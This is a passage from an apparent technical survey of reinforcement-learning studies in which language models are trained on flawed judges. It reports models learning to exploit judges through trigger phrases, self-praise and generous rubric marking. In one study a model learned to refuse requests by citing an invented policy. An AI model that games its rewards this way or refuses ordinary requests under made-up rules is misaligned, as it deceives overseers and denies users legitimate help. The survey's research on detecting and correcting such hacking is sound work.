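$$\text{correct: } 0.2(-0.6) + 0.8(1.4) = 1, \qquad \text{incorrect: } 0.7(-0.6) + 0.3(1.4) = 0.$$

The standardisation in ordinary GRPO cancels this correction for a judge with a positive J. For the misleading judge, whose J is negative, standardisation removes everything except the sign of J, so the correction only inverts the judge's rewards.

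El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also change what GRPO divides by. The corrected rewards vary partly because some answers are right and others wrong, and partly because the judge makes errors. Since they know the error rates, they can calculate the variance due to the judge's errors and subtract it. For the 0.9/0.3 judge and a model that is right half the time, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.67. Subtracting the 0.42 due to the judge's errors leaves 0.25, the variance of the true labels, and GRPO can divide by its square root. In a group of eight answers, the estimated variance is rough and can even be negative, so they set a minimum for it.

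Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, skip the group standardisation instead. They study judges with a positive J and offer two corrections. The backward correction uses $\hat r$ from the formula above, usually minus the average $\hat r$ of the other answers in the group. The forward correction replaces each advantage with

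$$r - \text{TPR}.$$

For the 0.9/0.3 judge, this gives an accepted answer +0.1 and a rejected one −0.9. A correct answer gets 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 on average, and an incorrect one gets 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.6, which is −J. Training therefore makes incorrect answers less likely and, on average, has no direct effect on correct ones. Correct answers still become more likely, because the probabilities of all answers add up to one.

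The forward correction needs only the TPR, and it doesn't divide by J, so it doesn't inflate the rewards when J is small. In tests with deliberately wrong estimates of the error rates, its results hardly changed, while the backward correction's results got worse when the estimates were too high.

### How much the corrections help

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped verdicts at random and measured the gains with Dr. GRPO for two small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a perfect judge, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% and Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.7%.

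| FPR | Correct answers rejected | J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected → corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1% → 71.8% | 60.1% → 70.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4% → 71.2% | 59.8% → 71.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9% → 70.6% | 53.0% → 68.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2% → 68.3% | 50.2% → 54.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4% → 56.3% | 35.0% → 38.5% |

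The correction also helped in all six Dr. GRPO comparisons on harder mathematics problems and in all six that used real reward models as judges. The largest gain with one of these judges was 6.7 points.

These gains are too consistent to be luck, but they may not require a noise model. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by the spread, so the corrected advantage is the uncorrected one divided by J. If J is the same for every question, the correction only increases the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty, which a developer could do without knowing any error rates. The Llama results suggest that this weight was too low, because three of the corrected runs beat the run with a perfect judge, although on average the correction can only restore the update that a perfect judge would give. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may act as regularisation.

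The evidence for ordinary GRPO is weaker. With two real reward models as judges, the full method raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 76.5% to 79.1% and from 72.4% to 75.2%. Runs that corrected the rewards without changing the spread estimate scored 72.8% and 73.1%. The standardisation should cancel that correction almost exactly, so these runs should have scored about the same as the uncorrected ones. With the first judge, the two differed by 3.7 points, which is more than either gain from the full method.

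Their estimates of real judges' error rates may also be too low, because they tested the judges on correct solutions, half of which they had damaged, for instance by changing numbers. A judge may find such planted mistakes easier to spot than a model's own. On these tests, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM had a J of 0.59, and one based on Llama 3.1 had 0.46. Yet training with AceMath gave lower accuracy in six of the seven comparisons between the two. Either the measured rates didn't hold for the answers that came up in training, or the errors weren't random.

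Cai and colleagues estimate the TPR during training, on the model's own answers. Their main judge is a rule-based checker that often rejects correct answers but almost never accepts wrong ones. They send a random 10% of its rejections to a small language model for a second opinion. If the checker accepts 60 answers and the small language model overturns two of the rechecked rejections, the checker has probably made about 20 false rejections. The estimated TPR is then 60/(60 + 20), or 75%.

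The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The runs in the last two columns both give credit for overturned rejections.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | With second opinions | With second opinions and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
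| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction improved on second opinions alone by 2.0 to 3.8 points, and the combination beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. But the correction replaces GRPO's group standardisation, which could account for part of the gain. The formula $r - \text{TPR}$ only subtracts a constant from every reward, which leaves the average direction of an unclipped update unchanged. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the constant matters in practice because training uses small batches, clipping and a KL penalty. A run that subtracts another constant chosen without reference to the judge's errors would be a useful comparison.

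### Why some studies find tolerance and others find large losses

In some experiments, training tolerates a high rate of random errors. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed all the rewards for a randomly chosen 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with a perfect judge. At 50%, where J is zero, training collapsed. They also trained on open-ended questions with reward models of different quality. A reward model that was right 85% of the time produced only slightly better answers than one that was right 75% of the time, but one that was right 65% of the time produced clearly worse ones.

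In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and reversed the verdicts on whole groups of answers. At reversal rates up to 20%, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the 89.0% from clean training. At 30% it was two points lower, and from 40% it dropped substantially. With only a few runs per setting, the uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

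By contrast, the noisy runs of El Mansouri and colleagues ended 0.2 to 30.7 points below the clean ones. The table compares some of these experiments.

| Model and task | What the flips hit | J | Score with a clean judge | Score with a noisy judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (Lv) | Whole questions | 0.2 | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, Python (Plesner) | Whole groups | 0.4 | 89.0% | 87.0% |
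| Qwen2.5-3B, Python (Rad) | Single answers | 0.3 | 20.8% | 14.6–16.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics (El Mansouri) | Single answers | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics (El Mansouri) | Single answers | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% |

The loss depends on J and also on whether the flips hit whole groups or single answers. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability $f$, the average advantage is $(1-f)A_i - fA_i = (1-2f)A_i$, which is exactly J times its original value.

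Flipping verdicts on single answers gives the same J as flipping whole groups but adds more noise. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct. Reversing all eight verdicts does no harm because every advantage stays at zero. Reversing only one gives that correct answer an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38 each. Groups with all correct answers become more common as the model improves.

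Plesner and colleagues found such a difference at a flip rate of 10%. Reversing whole groups lowered the best score of Qwen3 8B by about 1 point, while reversing single answers lowered it by 3.6. For GLM4 9B, the other model they compared, the drops were 0.5 and 3.9 points. Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected single-answer flips to have minimal impact on final performance. These results are evidence against that expectation, though there were only one or two runs with single-answer flips per model.

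The training budget also matters, because if noise slows learning, a run with a fixed number of steps ends with a lower score even if it would have caught up later. Lv and colleagues report peak scores from curves that had levelled off within 150 steps, so slower learning would have little effect on those scores. According to Gupta and Joshi, El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data.

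Regularisation also differed. Lv and colleagues used no KL penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues used one, which can lower final performance, and left out clipping in their main runs. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points, so some of the drop in performance may come from unstable updates that clipping would have limited.

The effect of the model being trained is harder to explain. Lv and colleagues conclude from Llama-3.1-8B's poor results under noise that tolerating it requires strong reasoning ability. Gupta and Joshi found that the same model collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, where J is still 0.4 and learning should in theory only slow down. But El Mansouri and colleagues found the reverse: the same noise lowered a Qwen model's score by 27 points and a Llama model's by almost nothing. These studies differ in several ways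 at once, so we can't tell from them how much each difference contributes.

Random errors can also damage abilities that the training did not target. Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics and then tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. It scored 73.9% both before training and after training on clean rewards, but 43.9% after training on noisy ones. Training with either correction kept the score at about 74%. Slower learning cannot explain a 30-point drop from the starting score. A developer who relies on a noisy judge should therefore test the model on unrelated tasks during training.

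### Can a model learn from random rewards?

A judge with a J of zero gives no information about which answers are correct, so a model should learn nothing from its rewards. But in 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that some Qwen models got better at mathematics when trained on wrong or random rewards. This result has several competing explanations.

One possible explanation for why training on random rewards can raise accuracy is clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20%. If a token has a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping restrains only decreases, with a lower limit of 0.72. If a token has a probability of 0.02, the limits are 0.016 and 0.024, and both can take effect. Random rewards push every token's probability up and down equally often, but clipping lets the probabilities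 of likely tokens rise more easily than they fall. The model then does more of what it already tended to do, which raises accuracy if its usual approach is a good one. Rad and colleagues show that clipping has no first-order effect when updates are small, so this explanation requires fairly large updates.

Another possibility is contamination, either of the test problems or of the training labels. If a model saw the test problems before this training began, any push towards its most likely answer could bring out a memorised solution. Testing it on problems written later would rule this out. As for the labels, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that earlier claims of robustness relied on contaminated datasets. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of one set of supposedly wrong answers, which the study had taken from a model's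 mistakes, were actually correct. Training on a key with only wrong answers led to a MATH-500 score 9 points lower. The objection about labels applies to experiments with wrong labels, but not to those with rewards drawn by coin toss.

A third explanation is that strong models can already solve the problems, and training only has to bring out that ability. Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for phrases such as "We know that" and "First I need to", without checking its answers. Its accuracy peaked at 70.2%, almost as high as with correct verdicts, and then fell as its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before giving an answer. The high peak supports this explanation, but the rewards consistently favoured one way of writing, so they weren't random.

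Supposedly random rewards can also contain a real signal. Plesner and colleagues kept a penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code, even when they reversed half of all groups. A model could learn the required format from that penalty and so score higher on a checker that looks for answers in that format.

The tests covered here that came closest to a J of zero found no substantial benefit for Qwen models. Rad and colleagues measured a gain of 0.6 points, and Lv and colleagues saw training collapse. Any gain from random rewards seems to depend on the model and the training setup. A developer can estimate how much a particular judge contributes by repeating the training with the same verdicts shuffled among the answers, then subtracting that run's gain from the original gain.

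## Training on a judge whose errors can be exploited

A model can make a judge useless by learning a phrase that the judge always accepts. For example, a judge has a J of 0.99 if it accepts every correct answer and only the 1% of incorrect answers that contain the phrase. Its J falls to 0 once the model uses the phrase in every answer.

Whether this happens depends on how strongly training reinforces the phrase compared with correct answers. Suppose that, at the start, 200 of the model's 1,000 answers are correct and 8 are incorrect but contain the phrase. If all accepted answers became more common at the same rate, the ratio would stay at 25 to 1 and training would end with 96% of answers correct. In practice, two things favour the phrase. It works on every question, whereas a correct answer to one question is no use on the next. And on a question the model never gets right, the judge accepts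 only answers with the phrase, and GRPO gives rare acceptances extra weight.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues studied this competition on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer, so they could corrupt the verdicts used for training and still track the model's true accuracy. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. At each step, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 problems.

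They describe four outcomes. In the ideal case, accuracy rises as it would with a perfect judge. In a delay, it rises more slowly but reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it stops rising at a clearly lower level. In a collapse, it falls, sometimes to almost zero. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems after training. Before training, the models' accuracy was 20.6% and 16.2%.

| Judge's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
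|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts a random 50% of incorrect answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
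| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

"Delay" is a generous name for OLMo's result with random false rejections, which was still 13.5 points below the clean run when training ended.

The plateaus come from a lack of contrast between rewards. With the near-miss judge, almost every answer soon earned a reward, so the advantages vanished and the model stopped learning while its arithmetic was still poor.

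The two keywords had different effects because the model answered differently with each. With "Certainly", it started with the word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote Python code that it could not run and made up the output. In one example it gave −33.054 for the sum above, which equals 79.637. Once nearly every answer contained the word, the judge's verdicts could no longer help the model recover its lost arithmetic.

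The pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, though the outcome can depend on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw did not harm it. But the near-miss judge, which caused only a plateau in the base models, made this model collapse at nearly every tolerance tested.

### Which triggers do the most damage

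A trigger is the feature that sets off a false acceptance. To explain the difference between a plateau and a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measure a trigger's conditional advantage. They take the answers $S_t$ that contain trigger $t$ and average the advantages that a perfect judge would have given them:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*.$$

With two correct answers in a group of eight, these advantages are again +1.73 for the correct ones and −0.58 for the rest. If the trigger appears in one correct and one incorrect answer, the trigger's conditional advantage is +0.58. If it appears in two incorrect answers, the conditional advantage is −0.58. A positive value means answers with the trigger are better than average.

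They then chose about 60 three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of OLMo's answers before training. For each phrase, they did a separate training run with a judge that accepted any answer containing it. Here are four of the results.

| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
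| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually caused a plateau. Even the rarer ones spread, because the model learned them along with correct arithmetic. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage died out if they were rare and took over if they were common. "Let me verify" was rare enough for training to suppress it, and the model learned almost normally. "Reason step by", which came from the prompt, took over, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

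These two measurements are more useful for explaining the results than for predicting them. The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, and one is only about twice as common as the other, yet final accuracy differed by 87 points between them. A developer would also need to know the trigger in advance and have trusted labels to compute the advantages.

The judge's initial error rate predicts how training will go even less well. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the judge accepted, leaving only those on one side of the right answer, the judge made fewer errors at the start but training went worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided judge taught the model to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

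The reliability of a trigger also matters. When "python" got answers accepted only 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the model never started using the word and learned almost as well as with a perfect judge. At that rate, a correct answer received twice as much reward, on average, as an incorrect one containing the word.

### Why false rejections usually do less harm

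A judge that only makes false rejections never rewards an incorrect answer. If it rejects correct answers that have a certain feature, the model can still earn rewards by giving correct answers without that feature. The model takes time to learn to avoid the feature, but then it trains on accurate verdicts.

Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case, a judge that rejected every answer in English. Its J was close to 0 at the start, because the models answered almost entirely in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to insert repeated words that made the language-detection software misclassify its English. After this delay, both models got better at arithmetic, whereas training on the "python" judge, which made very few errors at the start, destroyed the skill.

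False rejections can still do lasting damage if the model can't avoid them. If a judge rejects every answer on one subject, the model can't learn from its judgments on that subject. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, correcting an ordinary rule-based checker's false rejections raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

### Patterned errors that don't spread

A systematic false acceptance does little or no harm if the model can't turn it into a general habit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with errors already present in a real set of programming tests. MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version has about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks, with rewards from the original tests in five runs and from the extra tests in another five.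 Zhang registered the main analyses before collecting the data.

The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the extra tests, but models trained on the extra tests were only 0.20 points better on new tasks. The upper confidence limit for this gap was 0.75 points, half the margin that Zhang had set in advance for a meaningful loss. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones made up about 15% of rewarded programs both early and late in training. This share did not grow in 800-step runs with two other small models either, though for one of them the experiment would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

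The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and training barely changed how often they did so. Each mistake worked on only one task, so the models had no phrase or trick to reuse on other tasks. On the most affected task, all 55 wrong programs were different. When a correct and an incorrect program in the same group both passed, they earned the same advantage, as in the simple case where the ratio stays constant.

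The study is limited by its small models, its short tasks and its extra tests, which were an imperfect standard. Zhang checked all 2,821 apparent false acceptances in the main experiment and confirmed that only 48% were wrong programs. Some of the others were correct programs that the extra tests had rejected.

Errors in an answer key can do more harm, particularly when they match the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with answer keys that included wrong answers the model itself had given. Average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with a clean key when 10% of the key was wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of it was wrong. The model earned 149% more reward from the wrong key than from the clean one, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. It also explored less, and when it had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer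 problems than before training. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop".

They then tried five methods of repairing the training when half the answer key was wrong, including the forward correction described earlier, which was given the true error rates. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on a clean key.

Knowing the judge's overall rates isn't enough. Suppose the answer key is wrong on one question, and the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and the key's wrong answer 40% of the time. The judge accepts no correct answers and 57% of incorrect ones (40 out of 70), so J is −0.57. On a question with a correct key, J is 1. A correction based on average rates treats both questions alike, so it can't reverse the push on the first without reversing it on the second. Partial inversion would require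 knowing which parts of the key are wrong, and anyone who knew that could remove them.

Zhu and Kang also checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset in which models turn questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of the reference queries. Five models were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the corrected set than on the original. Models trained on the original set with the forward correction were still 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected set.

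### Language models as judges

When there is no answer key, the judge is often a language model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that reason in writing before scoring with judges that score straight away. They used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores. They then used the smaller judges' scores to train three small chat models, and the reference judge scored those models' answers.

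| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge (100 = perfect) | Reference judge's scores at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Low |
| No reasoning, 14B, with written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| Reasoning, 8B, not shown the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4B, shown the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B, shown the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

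All five judges eventually gave the trained models high scores. How closely a judge agreed with the reference judge before training did not predict whether the reference judge would also score those models highly. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the reward hacking but didn't prevent it.

The high scores in the last two rows went to bad answers. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 answers from a Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge. The model consistently refused the request, cited an invented policy that forbade it, and declared its refusal correct. The reference judge still gave such answers high scores after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to warn against them. On the creative writing part of a separate benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose this model's answers over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

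Developers often look for reward hacking by comparing the training judge with a stronger one, but here that comparison would have shown excellent progress. This happened only with judges that had learned from the reference judge's reasoning, so they may have picked up its weaknesses as well as its skill. The problem also occurs outside such experiments. According to Gupta and Joshi, both researchers and models in training have found short texts that make some widely used judges accept almost any answer.

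#### Biases planted in a judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases to see when hacking began. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets with four features each. In six of the eight cases, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478.

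They compared these dates with how the feature related to success in the first 60 steps. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
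| Following instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | Words of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each dataset, the model found a feature sooner if the feature correlated with success, as expected from the experiments on conditional advantage. Three points per dataset are not much evidence, but the order was the same at other bonus sizes.

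Self-praise, the last feature the model found, did the most damage. Training with a bonus for it gave a HealthBench score of 36.1, compared with 47.4 after clean training and 42.8 before any training. A developer who stopped monitoring after 400 steps with no sign of it would have missed it. Once discovered, the fixed format spread more slowly than the other features, probably because it was hard to produce. Qwen3-4B produced it 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

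#### Weak judges with written criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the biases that judges already have. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with a list of criteria (a rubric) that a judge marks as met or not met. GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B was the strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided the reference verdicts.

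Before training, the weak judge disagreed with the panel on 17% of the medical criteria and 24% of the scientific ones, while the strong judge disagreed on about 8% of each. Every 25 steps during training, Mahmoud and colleagues counted how many of the model's newly earned credits on the criteria were rejected by the whole panel.

| Training judge | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, scientific |
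|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

With the weak judge, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising when training ended.

Most of the wrong credits were ordinary marking errors, where the judge gave credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or covered roughly the right topic. The mix of errors hardly changed during training and was much the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many. The model could raise its score just by producing more answers of the kind the judge already marked too generously.

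### Can a stronger judge fix the problem?

A stronger judge clearly helped in that experiment, but it could not correct for flaws in the rubrics. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so the model could raise its score by adding material, and even a judge that applied the rubrics perfectly would reward worse answers.

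Training a judge to be more accurate on a fixed test can also give it new weaknesses. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to check mathematical answers. It did well on a fixed set, but when it was used to reward another model during training, its rewards diverged sharply from GPT-4o's verdicts after about 450 steps, and the other model's accuracy then collapsed. Training remained stable with a rule-based checker and with the same small model without the extra training.

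Developers can also train a judge to reject the texts that fool it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, this prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. However, a new search still found texts that made the retrained judges accept 9–31% of incorrect answers. Another possible defence is an opposing critic that points out an answer's flaws.

### Mixing in trusted verdicts

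Egashira and colleagues tested whether replacing the flawed judge with the exact checker at regular intervals could rescue training. For the judges that had caused a plateau, using the exact checker on one step in ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For the "python" judge, using it on one step in ten only slowed the collapse, but using it on one step in two prevented it.

In most cases, the model kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed judge accepted everything, so the model learned arithmetic only from the trusted steps. The flawed judge's false positive rate rose to 1, as it had without the remedy, but this no longer stopped the model from improving.

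This remedy takes many labels. A run of 500 steps with 256 answers per step uses 128,000 verdicts. Using trusted verdicts on one step in ten requires 12,800 of them, and using them on one step in two requires 64,000. A program can supply them for sums, but getting even the smaller number from human experts would be expensive. At that point the flawed judge also saves little, since the model is learning almost entirely from the trusted verdicts.

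### Auditing the model's current outputs

Detecting a problem with the judge takes far fewer trusted labels than training successfully despite it. An expert who checks a random sample of 50 accepted answers at each of two checkpoints will detect a rise in the share of wrong answers from 10% to 30% about four times in five. Ten samples of this size use 500 labels. Each sample has to come from the current model, because the judge may be much worse at assessing its answers than those of earlier versions. Gupta and Joshi cite one judge that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

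Audits also have to be frequent. In five of the six hacked runs that Wang and colleagues studied, use of the rewarded feature grew by at least 40% in the 100 steps after hacking began. A developer who regularly saves copies of the model can return to one from before the rise, but must then repair the judge, or the model is likely to exploit it again.

Some audits can start before training. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs per task and measured how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The results predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. About half of the false acceptances came from 18 of the 250 tasks, so a developer could start by repairing those tests. The method works for errors that are already common in the model's output, but 16 samples per task could easily miss a trigger the model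 rarely uses.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that reads training logs and compares early answers with late ones. It was given the scores but not told which bias they had planted. It flagged all six hacked runs and, with its best underlying model, estimated the step at which hacking began to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

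Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They ask the model to answer questions with the rubric in its instructions, then compute how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \bigl[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\bigr].$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $x$ is the question, and each log-probability is an average per token. As the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted, $\Delta$ rises towards zero. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judges' own scores kept rising until the end or very close to it, so they were not a useful warning. But $\Delta$ can't be used to detect a bad rubric, because it measures how closely the model's ordinary behaviour matches its behaviour under that rubric. There was also only one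 training run per setting.

### How far the evidence reaches

In an October 2026 synthesis of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Patterned errors that the model can't trigger do limited or gradual harm. Some studies found an imperfect judge good enough and others found noisy data destructive, largely because they tested different kinds of error.

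There is less evidence for remedies. Only seven of the studies tested a defence against exploitable false acceptances during training, each on one task or a few models. No method has been shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report a judge's error rates on the outputs of the model being trained, at the start and end of training. Researchers now often report only the judge's accuracy on a fixed set.

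The evidence behind the synthesis is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Several central results rest on a single run or a single pairing of model and judge. Gupta and Joshi compare the direction of effects but not their size, because the studies differ too much in models, budgets and reference standards. They found no mathematical theory of exploitable errors comparable to the theory of J for random errors, and no training experiments on judges of long tasks done by AI agents.

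## Combining many judges when some are hostile

A user with one judge needs trusted labels to find out whether its verdicts are informative. With several judges, the user can learn part of this without labels, from how often the judges agree. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method in 1979. They assumed that every judge has fixed error rates and that the judges err independently, meaning that among correct outputs, or among incorrect ones, one judge's verdict carries no information about another's. Under these assumptions, two judges can agree more or less often than chance only because both their verdicts depend on whether the output is correct.

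### Three judges and no answer key

Suppose half of the outputs are correct, and each judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect ones. Write an acceptance as a vote $v$ of +1 and a rejection as −1, and let $y$ be +1 for a correct output and −1 for an incorrect one. The product $vy$ is then +1 when the judge is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is J. Since $y^2 = 1$, the product of two judges' votes is

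$$v_A v_B = (v_A y)(v_B y),$$

and if their errors are independent, its average is $J_A J_B$. The left side contains only votes, so the user can measure it without knowing any right answers.

Suppose three judges, A, B and C, have J values of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.5. They are right 90%, 80% and 25% of the time, and C is hostile.

| Pair | How often they agree | Average product of votes |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
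| A and C | 30% | −0.40 |
| B and C | 35% | −0.30 |

Someone who knows only the last column has three equations in three unknowns. Multiplying two of the products and dividing by the third leaves the square of one judge's J:

$$J_A^2 = \frac{0.48 \times (-0.40)}{-0.30} = 0.64, \qquad J_B^2 = \frac{0.48 \times (-0.30)}{-0.40} = 0.36, \qquad J_C^2 = \frac{(-0.40) \times (-0.30)}{0.48} = 0.25.$$

The square roots are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The products also show that A and B have the same sign and C the opposite one. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this calculation to combine noisy sources of training labels. For a larger panel, the method repeats the calculation for many groups of three and takes the mean or median of the results.

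The method needs many verdicts when the judges are weak. If all three had a J of 0.1, each product would average only 0.01, and it would take about 40,000 outputs to distinguish that from zero.

### Weighting the votes

Once the user knows how accurate the judges are, the best way to combine independent votes is to add them up with log-odds weights:

$$w = \ln\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}} = \ln\frac{1+J}{1-J}.$$

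The weights are about 2.20 for A, 1.39 for B and −1.10 for C. C's negative weight inverts its votes. If A and B accept an output and C rejects it, the sum is 4.68, and the output is 99% likely to be correct. If A and C accept it and B rejects it, the sum is −0.29, so B and C narrowly overrule A, the best judge.

The weighted vote is right 91.5% of the time. A alone is right 90% of the time, and adding B's vote would not change any decision, because A's weight is larger. Adding C, the hostile judge, therefore improves the panel. A plain majority vote that included C would be right only 78.5% of the time, less often than A or B alone.

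A hostile judge acting alone does more harm by answering at random than by always answering wrongly, just as it would against a user who can invert its verdicts. Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth*, added annotators who gave the wrong label with a set probability and scored how hard each one's labels were to predict from the others'. The scores were symmetric around a probability of one half, so annotators who were nearly always wrong were as predictable as those who were nearly always right. Labels from annotators who guessed gave no information.

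### What fixes the common sign

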